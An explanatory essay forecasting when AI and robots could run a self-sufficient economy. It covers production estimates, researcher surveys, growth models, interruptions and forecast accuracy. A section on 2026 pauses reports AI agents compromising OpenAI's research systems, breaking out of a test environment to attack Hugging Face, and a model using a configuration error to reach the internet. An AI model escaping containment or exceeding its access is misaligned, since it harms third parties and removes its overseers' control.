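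A year or two is short compared with the production estimates in the last section. In Binder's model, reaching 20 million robots takes about four years even when machines can do every job, although a self-sufficient AI population could start with fewer. Cotra also allows for a second route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't say how much of her forecast rests on this route, and data on robot shipments don't show how likely it is. Lee doesn't rule it out, but thinks it could take decades.

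Lee's median forecast is fifty years. He thinks scaling up would take 10 to 20 of those years, which implies that a good enough prototype is roughly 30 to 40 years away. He reasons mainly from the slow spread of delivery robots and self-driving cars. In his debate with Cotra, he agreed that costs become quite predictable once mass production is under way. They disagree more about whether today's humanoids count as the start of that cost trend.

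Cotra said that over the next two or three years she would watch graphs of how fast robot hands were improving and how many humanoids factories were making. She would also watch whether general-purpose robots were getting better at handling small surprises, and whether machines were taking over more of the work in chip plants and power production. If robot AI stagnated, she would move her date to a later year.

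Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, and particularly how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The recent fivefold rise in shipments therefore appears to count against him, though most of those robots can't yet do much useful work.

Some published scenarios are faster than either forecast. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in 2025, AI systems no longer need people by 2030. The scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, so it doesn't give probabilities for its dates.

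### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

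The averaged curve for the automation of every occupation is very wide. Respondents collectively gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037, only a year after Cotra's date, and a 50% chance by 2116. The later date therefore doesn't mean they were confident that full automation is far off.

The surveys also ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The 50% dates for tasks are much earlier than those for occupations:

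| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be about the same. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected AI to be better than people at everything and then hardly used for several generations. Slow adoption wouldn't explain the gap, because respondents were asked what would be feasible and told to ignore adoption. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the people who ran the 2024 survey don't know why the gap is so large.

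*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines both sets of answers from the 2023 survey and estimates a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range probably summarises what the surveyed researchers believed better than either 50% date.

AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 results until September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio, about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation moved 66 years earlier. A forecast that moves so far in two years is weak evidence for choosing between 2060 and 2098. All these dates are for when machines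 could do the work, and building them would take additional time.

### Forecasts about desk work

Most well-known AI forecasts leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the forecasts of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic's staff and other Americans expect from AI.

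| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | About late 2025 | AI beats the best experts at all remote computer work | Probably the early 2030s |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
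| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | If before 2100, median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff | Published October 2026 | AI can do at least 80% of their own current work | Over half expect it by 2030 |
| American workers | Published October 2026 | As above | 5% expect it by 2030 |

The panel's even-odds date of 2050 assumes that such AI arrives before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would make that date somewhat later.

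Anthropic's staff and other Americans were describing different jobs. A programmer who expects AI to take over most of their work by 2030 doesn't necessarily disagree with a nurse or roofer who expects it to take over very little of theirs. But job differences don't explain the whole gap, since 91% of the staff and only 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

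Even very capable AI might leave most people in work for a while. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey in which economists gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. If that happened, they expected 59.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with 61.9% now. They evidently don't think such AI would lead to a machine economy within a few years.

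Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel where around seven of the ten speakers expected AI that could do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra asked about this, they switched to a weaker definition of that AI. So a forecast that "human-level AI" will arrive soon is poor evidence about when a machine economy will arrive, unless the forecaster says what the AI can do.

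### Dates from the history of growth

Another approach is to estimate from past growth, without considering robots, when growth might speed up. In his 1998 essay, the first of those described earlier, Hanson tracks the ratio of the world's growth rate to the rate of return on investment. In his model, growth can become very fast as this ratio nears 100%. He estimates that it rose from 13% in 1750 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. The remaining 32 percentage points would take about 140 years at the average pace since 1750, or 160 years at the pace since 1905. Both put the date close to 2150.

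The growth rate in this ratio includes population growth, which Hanson put at 1.4% a year in 1995. With income per person growing at 2% and a return of 5%, the ratio is (2 + 1.4) ÷ 5, or 68%. If the population stops growing in the 2080s, as the United Nations expects, and nothing else changes, the ratio will fall to 40%, reversing the trend on which the date of 2150 is based.

Hanson's later paper that year, on growth as a sequence of exponential modes, allowed for an earlier change, in which the world economy could enter a much faster mode within the next century. The reasoning, roughly, is based on how many times the economy doubled in each mode. Two million years of hunting, at 224,000 years per doubling, comes to about nine doublings. Farming, if it dominated for 7,000 years at 909 years per doubling, lasted just under eight. If industry also lasts eight doublings, at fifteen years each,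 it will take 120 years. Counting from 1900 puts the next mode in about 2020, and counting from 1950 puts it in about 2070. The choice of starting year is arbitrary, and two earlier transitions are too few to show that the number of doublings predicts the next one.

Roodman's model assumes a smooth acceleration instead of separate jumps. Its basic idea is that the growth rate, g, rises with the size of the economy:

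g = cYᴮ

Here Y is world output, and c and B are constants that he estimates from about 12,000 years of data, with random shocks added. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (Bg) years, where g is the current annual growth rate. With B at 0.5 and growth at 3% a year, that takes 67 years. For output to become infinite in 2047 with the same B, growth in 2020 would have had to be about 7%, much faster than the world economy has been growing.

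The usual explanation is that a feedback loop broke. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect fast growth think more people once produced more ideas, those ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. In rich countries, extra income no longer leads to larger families. Machines could restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more of them. The date would then depend on when machines can replace people, which we can't predict from the history of farming and industry.

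People who expect slow growth also distrust the ancient figures, which are mostly guesses. They prefer data from the past 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2% a year through electrification, television and computers. That record is better measured, but none of those technologies could replace human workers in general.

Hanson's later estimates for AI use a different method. In 2012 he extrapolated from AI researchers' estimates of how far their fields had progressed. If a field had covered a tenth of the distance to human level in twenty years, it would need another 180 years at the same pace. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that innovation mostly comes in small steps, so an event expected in two centuries is very unlikely to happen next year. If AI could instead arrive in a single leap at any time, an average wait of two centuries would mean a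 0.5% chance each year.

Part of his case has weakened since then. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience who thought human-level AI was almost here, and several prominent ones now think so. His own estimate may also have shortened, since the notes to a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, mention full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years. (They also mention a centuries-long pause in innovation, which could delay it much further.)

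### Building a date from stages

A forecaster can also divide the path to a machine economy into stages and estimate how many years each will take. The durations below are illustrative. The middle values for robots and closure are guesses, because nobody has good data on either.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do expert desk work | 2 | 6 | 24 | Clark's 2028, Cotra's early 2030s, the expert panel's 2050 |
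| Robots can do nearly all physical jobs | 1 | 4 | 15 | Cotra's year or two covers this stage and the next |
| Supply chain reaches closure | 1 | 5 | 20 | Lee thinks restarting chip plants without experts could take decades |
| Factories build enough machines | 5 | 10 | 20 | Production estimates for the low value, Lee for the others |
| **Total** | **9** | **25** | **79** | |

Starting in late 2026, these totals give 2035, 2051 and 2105. All three can mislead.

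This example assumes that the stages are independent and that each has a 25% chance of taking its low duration, a 50% chance of its middle one and a 25% chance of its high one. All four are then low in only 1 case in 256, and all four are high just as rarely. The total is between 18 and 53 years about 80% of the time, which gives a date between 2044 and 2079. Adding up the extremes therefore makes the range look twice as wide as it should.

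Adding up the middle values of the four stages gives 25 years and a date of 2051, which is too early. Closure can take four years less than its middle value or fifteen years more, and the other stages can also run over by more than they can finish early. The chance that at least one of the four takes its high duration is 68%. Across every combination of durations, the chance of finishing within 25 years is only about one in three, and the median total is 34 years, which gives 2060. Averages, unlike middle values, can be added, and those of the four stages add up to 34.5 years.

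The stages would in fact affect one another. Very capable AI could help design better robots, find missing manufacturing know-how and plan factories, so a quick first stage would make the others more likely to be quick. If the stages were so closely linked that their lengths always matched all the low estimates, all the middle ones or all the high ones, both problems would disappear. The totals of 9, 25 and 79 years would be exactly right, and the median date would be 2051. Partly linked stages would give results between these and the results for independent stages.

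The stages can also overlap. If engineers develop robots while AI is still improving, and factories multiply while the last gaps in the supply chain are closing, each pair of stages takes only as long as the slower of the two. With the original probabilities, the median falls from 34 years to 25, which brings the date back to 2051.

Cotra's forecast relies on this kind of overlap, but overlap alone isn't enough to reach 2036. With the durations used here, the chance of finishing within ten years is about 4% with overlap and under 1% without. The middle value for desk work is already the same as Cotra's, so most of the difference comes from the work after that, which she thinks could take a year or two and which takes at least five years here even when everything goes well. Lee's forecast requires longer durations than these, which give an 87% chance of finishing within his median of fifty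 years even without overlap.

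## What could interrupt progress, and how interruptions move the date

Most of the dates in the last section assume no major interruption, such as a war, financial crash or government ban. Some interruptions would only delay progress. Others would also undo earlier progress, as a war might if it killed the engineers who know how to run chip plants. A few would end progress permanently, such as human extinction before machines could maintain themselves.

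### Delays, resets and endings

Suppose that a machine economy needs another 30 years of work, and that interruptions come at a rate of 3% a year. On average, 0.9 interruptions will happen during those 30 years. If each one costs ten years, the expected wait is

30 + 0.9 × 10 = 39 years

If each interruption instead wipes out all progress since the start, people have to begin again until they get 30 clear years in a row. The expected wait is then

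(e^0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 49 years

If the first interruption ends progress permanently, the machine economy arrives only after 30 years without an interruption. The chance of that is e^(−0.9), or about 41%.

The other two cases have the same 41% chance that no interruption occurs and the date doesn't move. With resets, the median wait is only 38 years, but there is a 23% chance of waiting more than 60.

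The damage also depends on how much work is left. The 10-year and 50-year rows below roughly match Cotra's and Lee's forecasts.

| Work remaining | Average wait if each interruption costs ten years | Average wait if each wipes out all progress | Chance of arrival if the first is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13 years | 12 years | 74% |
| 30 years | 39 years | 49 years | 41% |
| 50 years | 65 years | 116 years | 22% |

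With ten years of work left, a reset pushes the date back less than a ten-year delay would, because it can erase at most ten years of progress. Resets more than double the wait when fifty years of work are left.

The 3% rate in these sums is only an illustration. The sums assume that the rate stays constant, that interruptions are independent, and that work goes at a steady pace between them. They also assume that no new interruption can begin during a ten-year stop. If one could, and each added ten more years, the average wait would rise from 39 years to about 43. Real interruptions probably cluster, since a war can cause a financial crash and a chip shortage at the same time.

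### Hanson's pause in innovation

A falling population would slow progress over generations, and Hanson thinks it could stop innovation for centuries. He argues that people find the easiest innovations first, which should slow growth, but a richer world can pursue more ideas, which should speed it up. He infers that the two effects cancel out, because the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time.

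In his blog post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson assumes that total innovation so far is proportional to the sum of all past economic activity. While the economy grows, each new decade makes up a large part of that total. Once the economy shrinks, each decade adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. He also expects other losses as companies lose economies of scale, keep patching old systems instead of replacing them, and employ an older workforce.

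One reader objected that innovation would slow but not stop. If the economy halved every 60 years, innovation would still be at half its peak rate after 60 years and at about a tenth after 200. The "pause" would be more like a gradual decline, though Hanson is right that total innovation would be limited.

He estimates that limit in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* An economy that halves every H years will produce a finite amount, however long it lasts. An economy of the same starting size that doubles every D years would produce that amount in

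T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years

If D is 24 years and H is 60 years, T is 43 years. Hanson assumes growth will continue for another 30 years before the decline, and adds those years to T. He uses population as a proxy for the economy and assumes a generation lasts 30 years.

| Children per woman | Halving time | Innovation still to come, in years at the past pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |
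| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |

Hanson concludes that at most a century's worth of innovation remains, and perhaps only half a century's. He doubts that better assumptions would change this estimate much. But if growth lasts until the United Nations' projected population peak in the mid-2080s, about 58 years away, the figure in the middle row rises from 73 to about 101.

He expects the decline and the pause to last several centuries. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that the population will eventually recover through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, who don't much mind a lack of innovation.

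### Jones's finite stock of ideas

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) gets a similar result from standard growth models. In the simplest model, everyone has some chance of producing new ideas, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population falls steadily, so does the growth rate.

Take his example, in which income per person grows at 1% a year and the population begins to fall by 1% a year. Growth drops to 0.5% after 69 years and to 0.25% after another 69. All future growth, added up, comes to

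0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1

Because growth compounds, income levels off at about 2.7 times (e¹) its starting level. It gets halfway there in about 97 years. Jones gives about 250 years, but his formula produces that figure for a population that falls by 0.5% a year. If ideas also get harder to find, at the rates he takes from earlier research, income levels off only 60–90% above its starting level.

In the simplest version of Jones's model, a population that shrinks by 1% a year will make only as much further progress as it would in 100 years at its starting pace. Kortum (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides responding to Jones, remarks that he isn't sure he would care if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times richer than us. But a machine economy can develop only if the remaining ideas include the ones it needs.

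| Progress still needed, in years at the starting pace | Time it takes while the population falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 years |
| 30 | 36 years |
| 50 | 69 years |
| 70 | 120 years |
| 90 | 230 years |
| 100 or more | never |

The same decline therefore causes a minor delay on Cotra's forecast, a substantial one on Lee's, and an almost permanent one if a machine economy needs another 90 years of research. If ideas also get harder to find, the limit drops from 100 years of progress to between 46 and 65.

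In the table, the decline starts immediately, whereas the world's population should keep growing for decades. But Jones points out that the population of the countries that create ideas matters most. Deaths already exceed births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain, and Chinese women have fewer than two children on average.

### Ways out of the decline

Countries could put a larger share of their people into research. Doubling the share would offset 69 years of a 1% annual decline in population, which is long enough to matter for most of the forecasts. This can't work forever, and SIEPR's *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress* gives Jones's reasons: the share can rise only so far, and each additional researcher is likely to achieve less.

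The world also wastes a lot of talent. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* describes the hope of "finding new Einsteins" among people once kept out of research by poverty in China and India or by barriers against women. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that better education can't make up for a population shrinking towards zero. He is surely right about the distant future, but better use of talent could postpone the problem by decades.

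Some evidence suggests that a shortage of young workers can even help. Researchers at MIT compared countries after the Second World War and found that those with more military deaths, mostly of young men, tended to have higher GDP per person later. But a country short of workers can adopt machines and ideas from elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. Higher income per person is also compatible with Jones's model, in which income keeps rising towards its limit. The more important point may be that scarce workers give employers a stronger motive to automate.

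Fertility could recover. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. A group of one million people that doubled every 25 years would still take about 250 years to reach a billion, and every generation would have to keep its parents' way of life. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) describes another possibility: living standards fall, people give up less by having children, and births rise again. But it treats continued decline as more likely.

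Hanson thinks governments could raise birth rates by paying parents enough, and that they could borrow the money, but he doubts that elites would accept the cultural changes. Jones finds that such policies can come too late. Once knowledge has accumulated and few people are left, another child adds so little to the world's ideas that even the best policy in his model lets the population shrink. In his calibration, that happens when productivity growth has fallen below 0.1% a year, so governments would probably have several generations to act.

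AIs that do research are the most promising way to offset a decline in the number of human researchers. To cancel a 1% annual decline, AI would only need to add the equivalent of 1% more researchers each year. Hanson and Jones both acknowledge that AI could keep ideas coming, but Hanson thinks human-level AI will be hard to reach in time and warns that policies to slow AI make it harder. Even Lee's median date for self-sufficient AI, one of the later forecasts, is several years before the projected population peak.

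The decline matters more if full automation arrives around 2098, as the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected. Even then, AI could do a growing share of research before it could do every job, though any essential research tasks that always needed people would still limit the pace of research.

### War, crashes, shortages and disease

TSMC's plants in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. A blockade could cut off new chips without damaging any already in use. If the stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, three years without new ones would leave the world with an eighth of the computing power it would have had. This would be a three-year delay if the plants then resumed work at their old pace. If a war killed or scattered the staff, the interruption would be closer to a reset, with the decades-long restart that Lee described. TSMC is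 building plants in the United States, which should gradually reduce this risk.

War can also speed up industry, as it did American production of tanks and synthetic rubber in the Second World War, and a government short of soldiers and workers might pay very high prices for robots. But a large nuclear war could destroy factories on every continent, along with the people who know how to rebuild them.

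A financial crash would probably delay the date by years rather than decades. AI companies depend on investors to pay for data centres long before the revenue arrives, and Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. If investors lost confidence, construction could stop within months. Buildings and power lines would survive the crash, but chips would become outdated while nobody replaced them. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. Both slumps lasted several years, and ordinary computers kept improving throughout.

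Shortages of power or memory would mostly slow growth without stopping it. Three companies make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips use. If a lack of memory held the growth of computing power to 50% a year instead of 100%, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of ten. The shortage of electricity is harder to measure. By August 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts, but many of these projects will never be built. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, it conditionally put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

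Pandemics have the widest range of outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and recovered the next year. By the textbook equation for output, a disease that killed a tenth of all workers would cut output by about 7%, or three to four years of growth at 2% a year. A much deadlier one could leave too few specialists to run chip plants and power grids, and in the worst case it would end progress permanently.

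### How long the stops of 2026 lasted

Several AI companies and one American state deliberately stopped some of their AI work or construction in 2026.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after it found that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That month its agents had also broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones continued.

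In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company repaired before resuming training on 1 October.

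Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model as a precaution, not in response to an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the training would start in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then.

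In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres on 3 August, and ERCOT stopped approving grid connections for large ones the same day. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to halt their permits.

| What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests by AI agents |
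| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least 6 weeks, still under way in early December | Smaller-scale research |
| Texas: permits for data centres | 8 weeks | Construction of permitted projects |
| Texas: grid approvals for large data centres | Nearly 17 weeks by 28 November, with no public sign of an end | Projects with their own power or outside the ERCOT grid |

The Texas stops lasted longest but had large gaps. Within days of the permit order, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. It later suspended the permits that had gone out despite the order. At a huge data-centre campus in Abilene, the last two of eight buildings probably came online around 1 November, while both stops were in force.

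Texas could still pause data center approvals for longer. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January. She promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December.

All these stops are much shorter than the ten years assumed in the first calculation. Even if the whole AI industry stopped for six weeks every year, 30 years of work would take only about 34. A stop at one company delays progress even less, because its competitors carry on. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, a gain far larger than the loss of six weeks.

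These cases are weak evidence of how long a stop could last if governments really wanted one. The companies chose when to resume, and Texas doesn't control the chips or the land outside its borders.

### Could restraint last?

Binder thinks regulation will slow automation but can't stop it for good. If one American state bans the robots, factories will open in the next. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. If both give them up, they still have to stop every other country. Any of those countries could become much richer within a few years by breaking the ban, and Binder expects that at least one would.

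The AI companies' proposals are more modest than a ban. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants American law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes another of his ideas, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more powerful model to improve later ones. If a new generation of models now takes six months, a 90-day wait would extend that to nine months at most. OpenAI's leaders propose limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising that limit as safety methods improve.

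An American law of this kind would soon run into Binder's problem. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. They could slow down for that long without falling behind, but a longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

Such an agreement doesn't look close. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, experts thought they were unlikely to agree to slow AI (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). When the two leaders met again in November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this, and that Trump opposes any global regulation of the technology. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026)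 thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

Nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging precedent for an agreement to limit robots. Eighty years after their invention, only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them. But robots would make a country rich, which nuclear weapons do not, so countries would be more tempted to break the agreement.

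Binder's argument is strongest once robots can do every job and any country can build them. Until then, the most capable AI depends on chips from a handful of companies, so a few governments could monitor or cut off the supply. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce before full automation than after.

Even after full automation, a country that broke the agreement would need time to benefit. One with 1% of the world's industrial output would need between six and seven doublings to match the rest of the world combined. At one doubling a year, other governments would have more than six years to notice the new mines and power stations. They could respond with sanctions or force, but they might also build their own robots, as Binder would expect. An agreement that collapsed in this way after ten years could still have delayed a machine economy by most of a decade, far longer than any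 of the stops of 2026.

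## Why the date is hard to forecast

Even if nothing interrupts progress, a small error in the assumed growth rate of robot production can move the forecast by decades. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Reaching 100 million a year would take 12.6 doublings, so the wait is 12.6 times the doubling time. The table uses growth rates that Denain and Rivière measured for different kinds of robots.

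| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 100 million a year | Date | Extra years to reach a billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids | 6 | 2031 | 2 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots | 11 | 2036 | 3 |
| 3 years | Average across all kinds of robots | 38 | 2063 | 10 |
| 98 months | Robot arms | 103 | 2128 | 27 |

Misjudging how many robots the economy needs by a factor of ten is a smaller mistake than picking the wrong row of the table.

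Early data don't show which row is right, because growth can slow without anyone noticing at first. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before. The first three doublings then take 22 months instead of 18, a difference that a few large government orders could hide. But reaching 100 million robots a year takes about 22 years instead of six.

Forecasters can also agree on where a trend starts and ends but disagree about the path between. Zaccone and colleagues assume there were 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and will be a billion in 2050. If the number grew by the same percentage each year, it would pass 100 million in 2045. The curve they borrow from Morgan Stanley passes 100 million in about 2039.

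### An event with no earlier case

No economy has ever automated itself, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate a date. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that still gives an answer in such cases. If something could have happened in each of the past m years and never did, the rule gives it a 1 in (m + 2) chance of happening next year and even odds of happening within m + 1 years. AI research began as a field in 1956, seventy years ago, so the rule gives even odds by 2097. By coincidence, this is almost exactly the date from the latest survey of AI researchers. Counting from about 1760, when the Industrial Revolution began, gives 2293. Counting from 2022, when the humanoid trend in the table starts, gives 2031. Each starting year is defensible, and the rule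 provides no basis for choosing among them.

Without data, people tend to fall back on their general outlook. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports on 34 people who estimated in 1997 how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nobody had used one since 1945. People who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities, and this correlation rose from 0.55 for the next ten years to 0.77 for the next hundred. Forecasts of a machine economy may work in a similar way. Lee says his long timeline comes from a strong intuition he formed while writing about robots.

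### The slowest part

A machine economy arrives only when the last of its essential industries can run without people. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six industries (mining, metals, machinery, construction, power and chips) a 90% chance of reaching that point by 2050. If the six outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 53%. With twenty essential processes, each at 90%, the chance falls to 12%. But if a single advance, such as a good general-purpose robot, would automate everything at once, and that advance has a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, the chance for the whole economy is also 90%.

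Two people could therefore agree about every industry and still disagree about the whole economy by a factor of seven. Cotra and Lee have a similar disagreement about whether general-purpose robots will take over most of the remaining jobs at about the same time.

Nobody knows which input will be the bottleneck. Gears, electricity, advanced chips and wiring are all candidates. Forecasters extrapolate what they can measure, such as test scores and shipments, so they can miss a bottleneck that nobody measures and predict too early a date. They can also predict too late a date by assuming that engineers won't get around a real shortage. If copper ran short, for example, engineers could replace most copper wiring with aluminium.

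### From a demonstration to a service

Lee had expected to see delivery robots everywhere. They were only boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour, and he told Cotra he didn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough, but they still spread slowly.

Waymo's step from 99% to 99.99% reliability means cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000, which takes between six and seven halvings. That takes about seven years if engineers halve the failure rate every year, and about thirteen if each halving takes two years. The time needed to reach a given reliability is thus as sensitive to the rate of progress as robot production is.

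Demonstrations reveal very little about a robot's reliability. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 61% chance of getting through fifty demonstrations without a failure, so an audience could easily mistake it for one that succeeds 99.99% of the time. In a job with 100 steps, the first robot would finish without an error only 37% of the time, compared with 99% for the second. To be 95% sure that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need to watch about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

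After that, a company still has to arrange repairs, get permission to operate and make a profit. Lee's two cases give good reason to expect a gap of years between a working robot and its widespread use. They are less useful for estimating how long that gap would be in factories, because delivery robots and taxis travel among the public, where a mistake can kill someone, while a factory robot can work behind a fence and stop when it encounters something it can't handle. Lee also picked both cases from his own reporting, not from a systematic sample of new technologies.

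### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast that the world will soon buy millions of humanoids can persuade investors to pay for robot factories and gear plants, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. For decades, chip makers treated Moore's law as a target and coordinated their research to meet it. OpenAI's forecast of an automated research intern by September 2026 was also the company's own goal.

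Warnings can push the date back. If people expect dangerous AI soon, companies may delay training and governments may pass laws, as some governments have begun to do. The voluntary stops of 2026 caused delays of only weeks, so this effect has been small so far. It would be much larger if a warning led to an international agreement.

People may also react to the same danger in opposite ways. Tetlock and colleagues point out that if nuclear deterrence is fragile, countries might respond by building more weapons or by supporting disarmament. A credible forecast that robots will soon make one country much richer could likewise lead its rivals to race or to negotiate. Even someone who understood the technology perfectly would have to guess which response the rivals would choose.

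Forecasts are also hard to judge afterwards because they can influence what happens. If somebody predicts a machine economy by 2040 and governments slow it down because of that prediction, the date will be wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Few people have tested forecasts that look this far ahead, because somebody has to collect them and then wait decades. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. By 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues could score all these answers.

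They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the table, "average only" is the score for forecasting the true average frequency for every country or border, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic | Years ahead | How often it happened | Average only | Non-specialists | Specialists |
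|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Looking 25 years ahead, the specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others, so accurate forecasts that far ahead are possible. On borders, however, specialists did no better than anyone else, and 25 years ahead both groups were only slightly better than the average.

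The study is small. Only 15 of the participants were specialists on nuclear weapons, and only three countries changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. The specialists considered nuclear war less likely than the other participants did, so a single nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have made their forecasts of it look worse than everybody else's.

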